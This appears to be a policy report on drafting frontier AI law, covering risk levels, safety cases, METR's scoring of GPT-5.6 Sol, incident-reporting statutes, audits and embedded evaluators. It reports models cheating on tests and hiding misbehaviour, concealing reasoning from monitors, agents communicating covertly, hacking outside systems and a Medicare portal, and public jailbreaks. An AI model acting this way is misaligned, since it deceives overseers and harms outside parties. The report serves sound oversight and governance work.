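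The outline borrows from two existing scales. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, mainly by how much of each radioactive substance they hold. Officials can weigh or calculate the amount and compare it with a threshold. Biosafety levels, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) helps to set, run from 1 to 4 and depend more on expert judgement. Specialists consider how an organism spreads, how badly it harms people and whether a treatment exists. Laboratories that work with Ebola use level 4, which requires measures such as sealed suits or cabinets and a dedicated air supply.

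An AI scale would have to resemble the biosafety levels, because nobody has found a quantity that measures a model's danger the way grams of plutonium measure a facility's. Biologists can study past outbreaks before they classify an organism, but a new model has no history, and its danger may change when someone gives it better tools. Six months is probably enough to describe four levels, but not to develop reliable tests for all of them.

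China is also working on grading AI safety risks. In September, its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), with an appendix that sets out principles for doing so.

An AI regulator could publish its levels but keep its assessment methods classified, so that a developer would at least know when to expect a review. An agency might want to keep the levels secret too, since a list of dangerous capabilities could help an attacker. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export-control rules have dealt with this problem for decades. Officials published the encryption strength or processor speed at which the rules applied, but kept their assessment methods classified.

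### What a safety case asks for

A safety case begins with a claim, such as "this model cannot give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon". The developer breaks the claim into smaller ones and supplies evidence for each. The developer can argue that a weak model is unable to cause the harm, but if the model is capable enough, the developer has to show that safeguards would prevent the harm or that the model would not attempt it.

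To assess a safety case, the regulator has to judge the whole argument, which takes more expertise than checking a promise or reading a test score. But it does not need to have foreseen every danger, because the developer has to show that the model is safe. A risk that nobody can test may go unregulated where common levels apply, whereas under a safety case the missing evidence should count against the developer. ControlAI, a campaign group, goes furthest, proposing to prohibit systems for which nobody can make a robust safety case about the capabilities of concern.

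Safety cases have a mixed record in other industries. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988, and they remain central to offshore regulation there. But in 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, even though its manufacturer had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet. An official inquiry found that those responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work largely as paperwork. Auditors of AI models could make the same mistake.

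### Which risks have usable tests

| Risk | What testers can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Whether a model breaks into a simulated network | Real networks have defenders, and better tools may reveal more ability |
| Biological weapons | Whether a model answers expert laboratory questions or helps novices with harmless laboratory work | Nobody can safely test the final steps |
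| Loss of control | Whether a model evades monitoring or disobeys in a staged situation | The model may recognise the test and behave well |
| Recursive self-improvement | How well a model does research tasks, and how much of the company's work it does | No agreed way to convert either into a rate of progress |

Cyber tests are the easiest to use because the result is usually clear, such as whether the model obtained a protected file. Biology is harder to test, but testers can measure some of the knowledge and practical help that a weapon-maker would need. Tests exist in both areas, but they still lack agreed methods, as Khan found, so an agency would have to choose a test, a level of effort and a passing score.

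The American AI Security Act, a House bill introduced on 10 November, largely stays within these limits. It would have the National Security Agency review models for serious cyber threats and for help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but not for loss of control or recursive self-improvement, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Loss of control is harder to measure because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Researchers have often relied on a model's written reasoning to understand its decisions. But sources quoted by Axios say some advanced internal models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving monitors misleading explanations, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*.

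Even good behaviour is difficult to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured, because if OpenAI could catch these obvious faults, it would probably also catch worse ones. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The amount of misbehaviour found in testing therefore isn't much use as a statutory standard, because either an increase or a decrease can be cause for concern.

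Companies have numbers on RSI but no agreed way to interpret them. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's engineers produced about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An agency could verify that figure and still not know whether AI progress had sped up eightfold, twofold or hardly at all.

### How one model got three scores

METR also tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, a common yardstick for progress towards automated research. The horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task would take a skilled person. It does not measure how long the model can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. METR gives the model software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results:

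probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person would need for the task, *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways. The last column of the table shows what would happen under a hypothetical law requiring extra safeguards above 24 hours.

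| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Extra safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – | Yes |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten 24-hour tasks. It solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards the attempts where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model falls below the 50% line only if cheating counts as failure.

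Each treatment of cheating has some merit. Stealing the answer is not evidence that a model can do the work. However, a regulator worried about loss of control would not want to score it as zero, because it shows that the model can get around restrictions.

A drafter could remove the contradiction in one sentence by specifying METR's standard method. The result would still be uncertain, because 24 hours lies well inside the interval of 5 to 40 hours. The statute could instead compare the top of the interval with the limit, in which case GPT-5.6 Sol would need extra safeguards under all three treatments. That rule would be consistent, but developers would have to add safeguards whenever the test was too imprecise to rule out a result above the limit. METR thought the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

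METR's method had worked better on an earlier, weaker model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated that model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, clearly below the threshold of a 24-hour rule. LawAI calls it "governance misspecification" when a rule fails because a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the legislature cares about, stops working as intended. A time horizon written into a statute could fail this way just as models became capable enough for the rule to matter.

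METR did not consider any of its three numbers robust, but it still judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. This is a good reason to let an agency weigh several kinds of evidence when it applies a standard. However, a company could then challenge the agency's judgement, and the agency would have no decisive number to defend it.

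### The case against approving models one by one

Alek Westover's objection to case-by-case regulation starts from this weakness. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) considers a system in which a company can deploy a model only if auditors find its safety case convincing. If they don't, the company has to halt development until it has addressed their concerns.

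Westover mainly argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and he expects them to approve dangerous models. Vague standards would also make it easy to treat a favoured company more leniently.

Westover separately objects that even if auditors had a magic box that could tell them whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, a foreign government might still steal the model, or the recipe for making it, from a company with poor security. He also compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, since the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

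The claim that nobody can make a compelling case is persuasive for the most capable models but less so for weaker ones. A developer can still show that a model lacks the ability to cause a particular harm, as METR's judgement about GPT-5.6 Sol suggests, though this will become harder as models improve. The prediction that auditors would give in depends on the institution as well as the science, because a regulator could instead refuse every unconvincing case, which would stop too much. Westover acknowledges this possibility and worries that a long halt could let an adversary build powerful AI first.

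He would rather start with rules that do not depend on judging a model. One would bar companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, which an inspector could largely check from dates and logs. Another would limit how much computing power companies use for that research.

His colleagues Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean work out the second idea in more detail in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company cuts the share that goes to improving capabilities from 64% to 19% and uses most of the rest to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement, by a year.

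These rules also have definitional problems. If a team trains a more capable model to study its safety, a company under a cap has an obvious reason to label the work as safety research. Still, an auditor could settle that dispute more easily than one about whether a model will try to escape. The greater drawback is that a general cap slows harmless research along with dangerous research, and it does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model it already has. Regulators would need something like Westover's rules for the pace of research and a separate standard for individual models.

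### What the nuclear precedent shows

American nuclear law shows that a danger standard can work without a precise definition. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the regulator must find that a reactor will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" before licensing it. Congress did not define those words, and the Atomic Energy Commission, and from 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gave them meaning through technical rules and licensing decisions.

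In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required. Two years later the court allowed the NRC to keep applying the standard case by case without a precise definition. Congress could write a similar standard for AI, and *Loper Bright* need not prevent it if the statute expressly authorized the agency to decide what protection is adequate.

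The precedent weakens the general claim that case-by-case approval cannot work, but it does not fully answer Westover, because engineers can calculate much of a reactor's risk. If a pump and its independent backup each fail 1 time in 100, both should fail together about 1 time in 10,000. In 1986 the NRC adopted a goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death, and engineers could estimate whether a plant met it.

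AI developers cannot yet calculate risk the way nuclear engineers do. Two monitoring systems that each miss 1 in 100 attempts to evade them might both miss the same attempt, because a model that has learned to deceive one may be able to deceive the other. Unlike a reactor, a model may also behave better when it is being inspected, and it can be copied overnight.

The government had another advantage with nuclear power, since it had developed the technology itself and employed many of the experts. Even so, the Atomic Energy Commission did not adopt its general design criteria until 1971, 17 years after the Act. An AI regulator would start with less knowledge than the companies it supervised and have much less time to catch up.

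### A different standard for each risk

A statute could combine the approaches and match each to what people can measure. For cyberattacks, Congress could set the first threshold itself. It might require developers to apply prescribed safeguards to any model that took over a standard simulated company network in at least 10% of attempts when its own safeguards were switched off. The agency would replace that threshold by rule within 180 days. The 10% figure is somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but a company could test for it. A similar rule could cover biological weapons, using laboratory questions that the agency kept secret so that nobody could train a model on them.

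For loss of control, the statute could begin with events and precautions that an inspector can check. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, recommends examining the actual pathways to catastrophe. Its writers claim no expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers assessing claims about nuclear power and other environmental risks, and their advice is useful to a drafter. In the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents communicated covertly through message boards and hacked into outside databases. A rule could require developers to block unauthorised connections, monitor communication between agents and regularly practise shutting them down, without anyone having to determine the agents' goals.

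Those precautions may not be enough for a model that can defeat them. Once tests show that a model can, the developer should have to present a safety case before using it further, and the agency should reject any case that doesn't convince it. Until someone finds a better measure, RSI needs a rule based on time or computing power, such as the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei proposes.

Congress could also adopt a goal like the NRC's and state how much risk of death a frontier model may add. Nobody can yet calculate whether a model meets such a goal, so the agency's director would have to decide whether a safety case was convincing and publish the reasons.

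## What developers must report

An official who has to judge a safety case gets almost all the evidence from the company that wrote it. A statute therefore has to specify what developers must disclose routinely and how quickly they must report damage caused by a model. Between them, the American state laws use a published safety framework, a report on each new model, confidential filings, incident reports, and protection for employees who raise concerns. A new statute could copy much of their wording. The main exception is the definition of an incident, which probably doesn't cover the best-known incidents of 2026.

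### The published framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must address. They include the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses them, its protection of unreleased model weights, and its handling of risks from internal use. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

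A company can address all ten subjects without revealing much. California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's wording is slightly better, since a company with no procedure would struggle to describe one in detail, but a court would still have to decide how much detail is enough. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists the level of detail among the choices California still has to make as it implements its law.

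A workable clause would require the company to fill in a form instead of writing a general description. For each danger, the company would state the capability that calls for extra safeguards, the test that measures it, the result that triggers the safeguards, what those safeguards are, and the job title of the person who decides. A sentence like "We carefully evaluate cyber capabilities before release" would provide none of this information. The company would publish the form and send the agency a complete copy the same day.

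### The report on each new model

SB 53 also requires a frontier developer to publish a report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every developer must give its website, contact information, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any restrictions on use. These details may interest customers, but they reveal almost nothing about danger. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outsiders took part. The Illinois General Assembly has added a requirement that these summaries be machine-readable, which should make companies easier to compare.

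A summary of results is not much use without the test conditions, as METR's three scores for one OpenAI model showed. Developers should therefore have to report the exact version tested, whether its safeguards were on, the tools and computing power the testers gave it, how the testers scored cheating, and any later changes to the model. A report that first appears at release cannot affect the decision to release, so the agency should receive it perhaps 30 days before release, and the public should receive it on release day.

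All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. The ban extends beyond the required documents, so it could also cover what a chief executive tells a reporter. A drafter should keep it, because otherwise a company could file a careful report and contradict it elsewhere.

### Confidential filings and disputed redactions

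Some information is too sensitive to publish but still useful to a regulator. SB 53 requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. In New York, a developer can use a different schedule only if the state's AI office agrees.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which also wrote *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, has recommended amendments to SB 53. It points out that a developer can limit what California learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly. The amendments would require developers to report quarterly on each category of catastrophic risk and on automated AI research, and to send an update within 24 hours if a risk substantially exceeded the level last reported. A company that had done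 no assessment would have to disclose that.

The state laws let developers remove material from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. But the California and Illinois laws don't name anyone who can overrule a redaction. In Illinois, outside auditors will be entitled to the unredacted documents, but the state may receive only a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

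To fix this, the developer could send the agency the full version on the day it publishes the redacted one. Anyone could challenge a redaction, and the agency would have to rule within 30 days. If the agency decided to release the material, the developer would have ten working days to ask a court to block the release. Federal agencies already follow a similar procedure for public-records requests. Under a 1987 executive order, they normally notify a company before releasing its confidential business information, and the company can object and then sue.

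Drafters also need to check their cross-references. New York exempts internal-use assessments "pursuant to" section 1421 from public-records requests, but the duty to file summaries of them is in section 1422. Illinois exempts employee reports made under section 30, although its whistleblower provisions are in section 20. Judges would probably apply both exemptions as intended despite the errors, but a company deciding how candid to be would rather not rely on that.

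### Incident reports

The next table compares the four incident rules. The New York and Illinois rules take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Trigger | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Any of four "critical safety incidents", listed below | 15 days from discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | The same four | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
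| Illinois SB 315 | The same four | 72 hours from learning such facts | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU duties protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |

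The four incidents in the state laws are:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

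If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

New York and Illinois count the reporting deadline from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This is better than the rule in California's SB 53 because it is harder for a company to delay. Under SB 53, a company could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until its internal investigation ended, perhaps weeks after engineers saw the first signs.

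SB 53's report is also very short, and later updates are optional. LawAI notes that the law does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report. A better clause would require two documents. The notice due within 72 hours would give the date, the model, the systems it reached and whether the problem was continuing. A full report 30 days later would explain the cause, how the company found out and what it had changed. LawAI also proposes requiring developers to preserve the evidence for five years.

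House Democratic committee leaders want faster reporting and have asked five companies to report "misalignment and safety incidents" within 48 hours, according to the National Law Review. That category is broader than any of the statutory definitions. Democrats will have subpoena power in the House from January 2027, so a committee could then demand records of past incidents from a company that ignored the request. But a subpoena would not create a standing duty to report future incidents.

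### Why the trigger is harder to write than the duty

A legislature can write the duty to report in one sentence, as the US Congress did in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). A covered company has to notify the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a "covered cyber incident" has occurred. Congress left CISA to define by rule which companies and incidents are covered.

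CISA's April 2024 proposal covered "substantial" incidents, such as a substantial loss of a system's confidentiality or a serious effect on the safety of a company's operations. CISA estimated that the rule would apply to more than 300,000 organisations, and many businesses complained that the definitions were too broad. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and Khan noted that this left the definition unsettled. The delay also postponed the 72-hour reporting requirement, because the duty to report begins only when a final rule takes effect. Congress could have avoided this by writing a narrow interim definition into the statute.

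Any trigger for reporting AI incidents has drawbacks. If companies only have to report incidents that cause harm, the regulator learns nothing from a dangerous failure that happened to hurt nobody. For example, if a foreign government stole a model's weights, the first item in the states' definition wouldn't require the company to report the theft until somebody died or was injured. If the trigger depends on a judgement, such as whether risk has "materially increased", a company's lawyers can usually find a reason to say that it hasn't.

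LawAI prefers to base reporting on events that a company can observe. Developers would have to report the theft of unreleased weights, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, or a model circumventing its developer's controls, whether or not harm resulted. They would also have to report near misses. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The Office of Emergency Services could add further events by regulation.

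This is the best approach, but it could produce too many reports. If a company runs ten million agent sessions a day and an agent gets around a minor restriction in one of every 100,000, the company would file 100 reports a day. Most would be trivial, and officials might miss the serious one. Singer and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the choices California has yet to make. The simplest solution is to require companies to report within 72 hours when a model reaches a system outside the company or threatens its weights, and to report each quarter how many cases they contained.

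California may soon adopt a broader definition. A state executive order, N-9-26, directs the Government Operations Agency to recommend amendments that would cover loss-of-control incidents, but the legislature would still have to pass them.

### How one definition narrows the EU duty

The EU has this difficulty because legislators first wrote the AI Act for AI systems with a specific purpose, then added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The added rules require providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", but use a definition written for AI systems.

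According to LawAI, "serious harm to property" in that definition appears to mean harm to physical objects. On that reading, a model could break into another company's computers and copy its files without causing a serious incident. The European Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines that treat a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model as a serious incident. The voluntary Code of Practice contains similar wording and gives signatories five days to make an initial report of such a breach, but neither document is binding on courts.

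Even the Commission's wording could refer only to attacks on a model. LawAI thinks it also covers attacks by a model, because one of the Commission's examples is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. This interpretation fits the purpose of the law, but a company deciding whether to file a report shouldn't have to infer it from the prefix "self-" in one example.

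OpenAI reported the July attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. It did not report an episode in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI reported only one of the two. It is also unclear whether the Act covers purely internal models. LawAI argues that a report should cover such a model if the incident also involved a model already on the European market, but an incident involving only internal models might go unreported.

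### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. The last column below shows when each reporting period would have ended if the incident had met the trigger. It gives a range because OpenAI could have found out on any day in August.

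| Clock | Did the incident start it? | Deadline if it had |
|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | Probably not | 16 August to 15 September |
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | No, not yet in force; the trigger is the same as California's | 4 August to 3 September |
| EU Code of Practice, 5 days | Arguable | 6 August to 5 September |
| House Democrats' request, 48 hours | No legal duty, but it fits the description of a safety incident | 3 August to 2 September |

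SB 53 was in force, but no deaths or injuries are known, and opening files on one portal does not cause $1 billion in damage. The agent's conduct would count as deception only if the agent had misled OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Unauthorised access to a portal does not by itself prove that the agent misled OpenAI or that the risk was higher.

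In Europe, the reporting duty already applied in June, although the Commission could not enforce it until August. The incident would have to be reported only if the Commission's guidelines cover attacks by a model, the breach was "serious", and the Act covered the model. LawAI says OpenAI has not disclosed whether it reported the breach to the AI Office.

The deadlines would not have helped much, because at least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the incident. Cutting California's deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would not shorten that delay. LawAI proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. A drafter could also borrow from the US rules on medical privacy, which treat an organisation as having discovered a breach on the first day it would have known about it through reasonable diligence.

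None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell the people who ran the portal. The reports go to officials in Sacramento, Albany, Springfield or Brussels, who might or might not pass them on. Data-breach laws generally make the organisation that held the data notify those affected, but it cannot do so if it doesn't know about the intrusion. The following clause would cover the case:

1. A developer must notify the agency and the owner of the affected system within 72 hours if a model it operates gains unauthorised access to an outside computer system, whether or not harm results.
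2. The period begins when the developer learns of the access, or when it would have learned of it through reasonable monitoring.

Lawyers could still argue about whether access was "unauthorised" if a website had left private files unprotected. But an engineer could settle most cases from the logs. OpenAI would have had to tell Australia by early September at the latest, or by 22 June if reasonable monitoring would have caught the access the next day.

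### Employees who raise concerns

A company can also decide that an awkward event does not meet the definition, and outsiders will rarely know enough to disagree, though an employee might. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Each quarter, they must share the reports with their officers and directors, but an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it.

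SB 53 makes it fairly difficult for a company to invent an excuse for dismissing an employee who made a disclosure. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The employee can also recover legal fees. Illinois copied most of California's protections but left out this burden of proof and the recovery of legal fees, so the California text is the better model for a drafter.

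California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act protect too few potential whistleblowers. SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which could exclude contractors and an engineer who finds something alarming while doing other work. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a violation, but a serious danger may not break any law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York have to rely on the state's general law.

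A workable clause would protect anyone who works for the developer, including contractors and former employees, and let them report directly to the agency that receives incident reports. Illinois allows this. California's special protections do not list the Office of Emergency Services as a recipient, even though that office handles developers' own reports.

### Objections to disclosure

Companies worry that reports will reveal trade secrets. An incident report doesn't have to contain a training recipe, and a regulator can keep sensitive test questions confidential, so this concern is mainly a reason to write good redaction rules. But the law should specify from the start what the agency may publish. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide company could have a claim for compensation over trade secrets it had submitted under a statutory promise of confidentiality,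 but not over data it submitted when the law already allowed disclosure.

In the United States, mandatory reporting also raises a free-speech problem. Courts usually let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. But in 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two state reporting requirements. One made social media companies explain how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The other made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. Keeping reports confidential would not by itself answer the objection, because the court ruled against the children's requirement even though the law kept the assessments confidential.

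A safety framework is easier to defend because it concerns weapons, cyberattacks and the company's own precautions, not opinions about what people may lawfully say online. Incident reports are easier still because they concern questions of fact, such as whether an agent entered a government portal on 18 June. A drafter can reduce the legal risk by asking which test the company ran and what happened, rather than whether the company considers its model dangerous. SB 53's severability clause would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one duty.

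Security is the most serious objection, because an office that collected every developer's unfixed weaknesses would attract foreign spies. The first notice should therefore leave out details an attacker could use, and officials could read those at the company. Too much secrecy is also risky, because other developers' models may have the same flaw. SB 53 lets California share incident reports with the federal government and some state bodies, but not with those developers. LawAI recommends letting the state warn them confidentially.

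## Who tests and inspects

A developer's reports contain only what the developer noticed and chose to include. To check them, a regulator can have government staff test the models, make the developer hire an auditor, or put examiners inside the company. Anthropic has tried a voluntary version of the last option since October, and the results so far show that an insider can find out a lot, though the public may see little of it.

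### Government staff test the model

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute test models before release under voluntary agreements. A company gives the institute's staff early access to a model, and sometimes a second version with the safeguards switched off. The staff spend days or weeks trying to get it to help with dangerous tasks, and send the company their findings. The company decides what to change and when to release the model. Taxpayers fund the testing, and the public usually sees at most a summary of the findings.

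In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American team tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and they worked in most cases. The institutes published their findings in November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. No law required Anthropic to wait for the findings or act on them.

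OpenAI's blueprint would make the CAISI test compulsory but give CAISI no power to block a release. According to the text that Khan annotated, the blueprint would also require the developer to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. That would be an improvement, because a company that ignored CAISI's advice would have to do so in public.

The EU AI Office has stronger powers. It normally starts by asking a provider for documents. If these don't show whether the provider is complying, or if the office suspects a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model, including the source code, and appoint outside experts to test it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. But these powers are for investigating particular models. The AI Act has no routine government test before release, so the office may first examine a dangerous model months after the public starts using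 it.

### The developer hires an auditor

Illinois will be the first state to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, so its duty would begin that April.

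The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Act sets criteria for the auditor's independence, including financial independence, as the law firm McDermott notes in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The auditor sees the company's unredacted documents and checks whether it has met the Act's requirements for safety frameworks. The Act also has rules on reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). If the auditor finds a violation, the attorney general can sue, but the audit itself does not take a model off the market.

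Suppose a company's framework promises 100 attempts at a cyberattack test before each release, but the company makes only 60. The auditor can establish this from the logs. The audit does not cover whether 100 attempts would have been enough or whether the model is dangerous.

Late amendments to the Illinois bill clarified auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. They responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency agency, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Anthropic therefore had some influence over who may audit it. Legislators can hardly avoid consulting the companies on such details, but they should have someone outside those companies check the advice.

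In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a California register of AI auditors. In the bill's 2025 version, auditors had to enrol before carrying out any audit required by state law, and the public could report an enrolled auditor's misconduct. The register is of little use for frontier models yet, because SB 53 does not require an audit. Congress or another state could combine California's register with Illinois's audit requirement.

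Newsom also signed SB 813, which grew out of a 2025 proposal to let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. That proposal would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. Such protection would encourage companies to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. A law that offers it should therefore let the state choose which organisation examines which company.

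Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Baker Botts summarised, would require registered evaluators to warn the Department of Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours. This duty is worth copying because an ordinary auditor reports to the client rather than to the government.

However, the duty applies only to the risks the bill covers, and automated research is not one of them. It would not apply if an evaluator discovered that a company had misled the public about how fast its models were improving. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, possibly including Illinois's audit rule. A drafter should at least keep the state audits in force until the federal evaluators start work.

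### Examiners inside the company

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keeps teams of examiners at the biggest national banks year-round. They can inspect any of a bank's records and question its officers under oath. They report any weakness to the bank's managers and board, who must correct it, and the OCC can follow up with a formal order. Banks pay regular fees to the OCC, which pays the examiners, so no bank hires its own examiners. The findings are confidential, and even the bank may not publish them.

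The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting resident inspectors at nuclear power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The inspectors watch maintenance work, attend meetings and can turn up in the control room at night. The plants pay for this through fees to the NRC, which publishes most of the inspection reports. The NRC has traditionally moved inspectors after no more than seven years to keep them from growing too close to plant staff.

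The NRC's rule would be a good model for an AI statute. It entitles inspectors to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", requires the owner to give them rent-free office space, and forbids staff to warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

In the United States, a permanent right of entry raises a constitutional question, because the Fourth Amendment limits searches of business premises. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case about hotel registers, the Supreme Court held that a business must normally have a chance to contest an inspection before a neutral decision-maker. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but the Court noted that it had recognised only four, including mining and firearms sales. Banks and nuclear plants accept inspection as part of their charters and licences, but frontier developers have neither. Congress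 could create a licence for them or, more simply, let a developer take a disputed inspection demand to a judge within a few days.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic explained its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Some material relevant to the company's safety work would help criminals or competitors if published, so the company lets outsiders see it and report their conclusions. It says evaluators should be experts who hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially.

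Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR accepts access and tokens for its evaluations but no payment, according to its *Featured Research*. It relies on donations and announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

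Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can dispute them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

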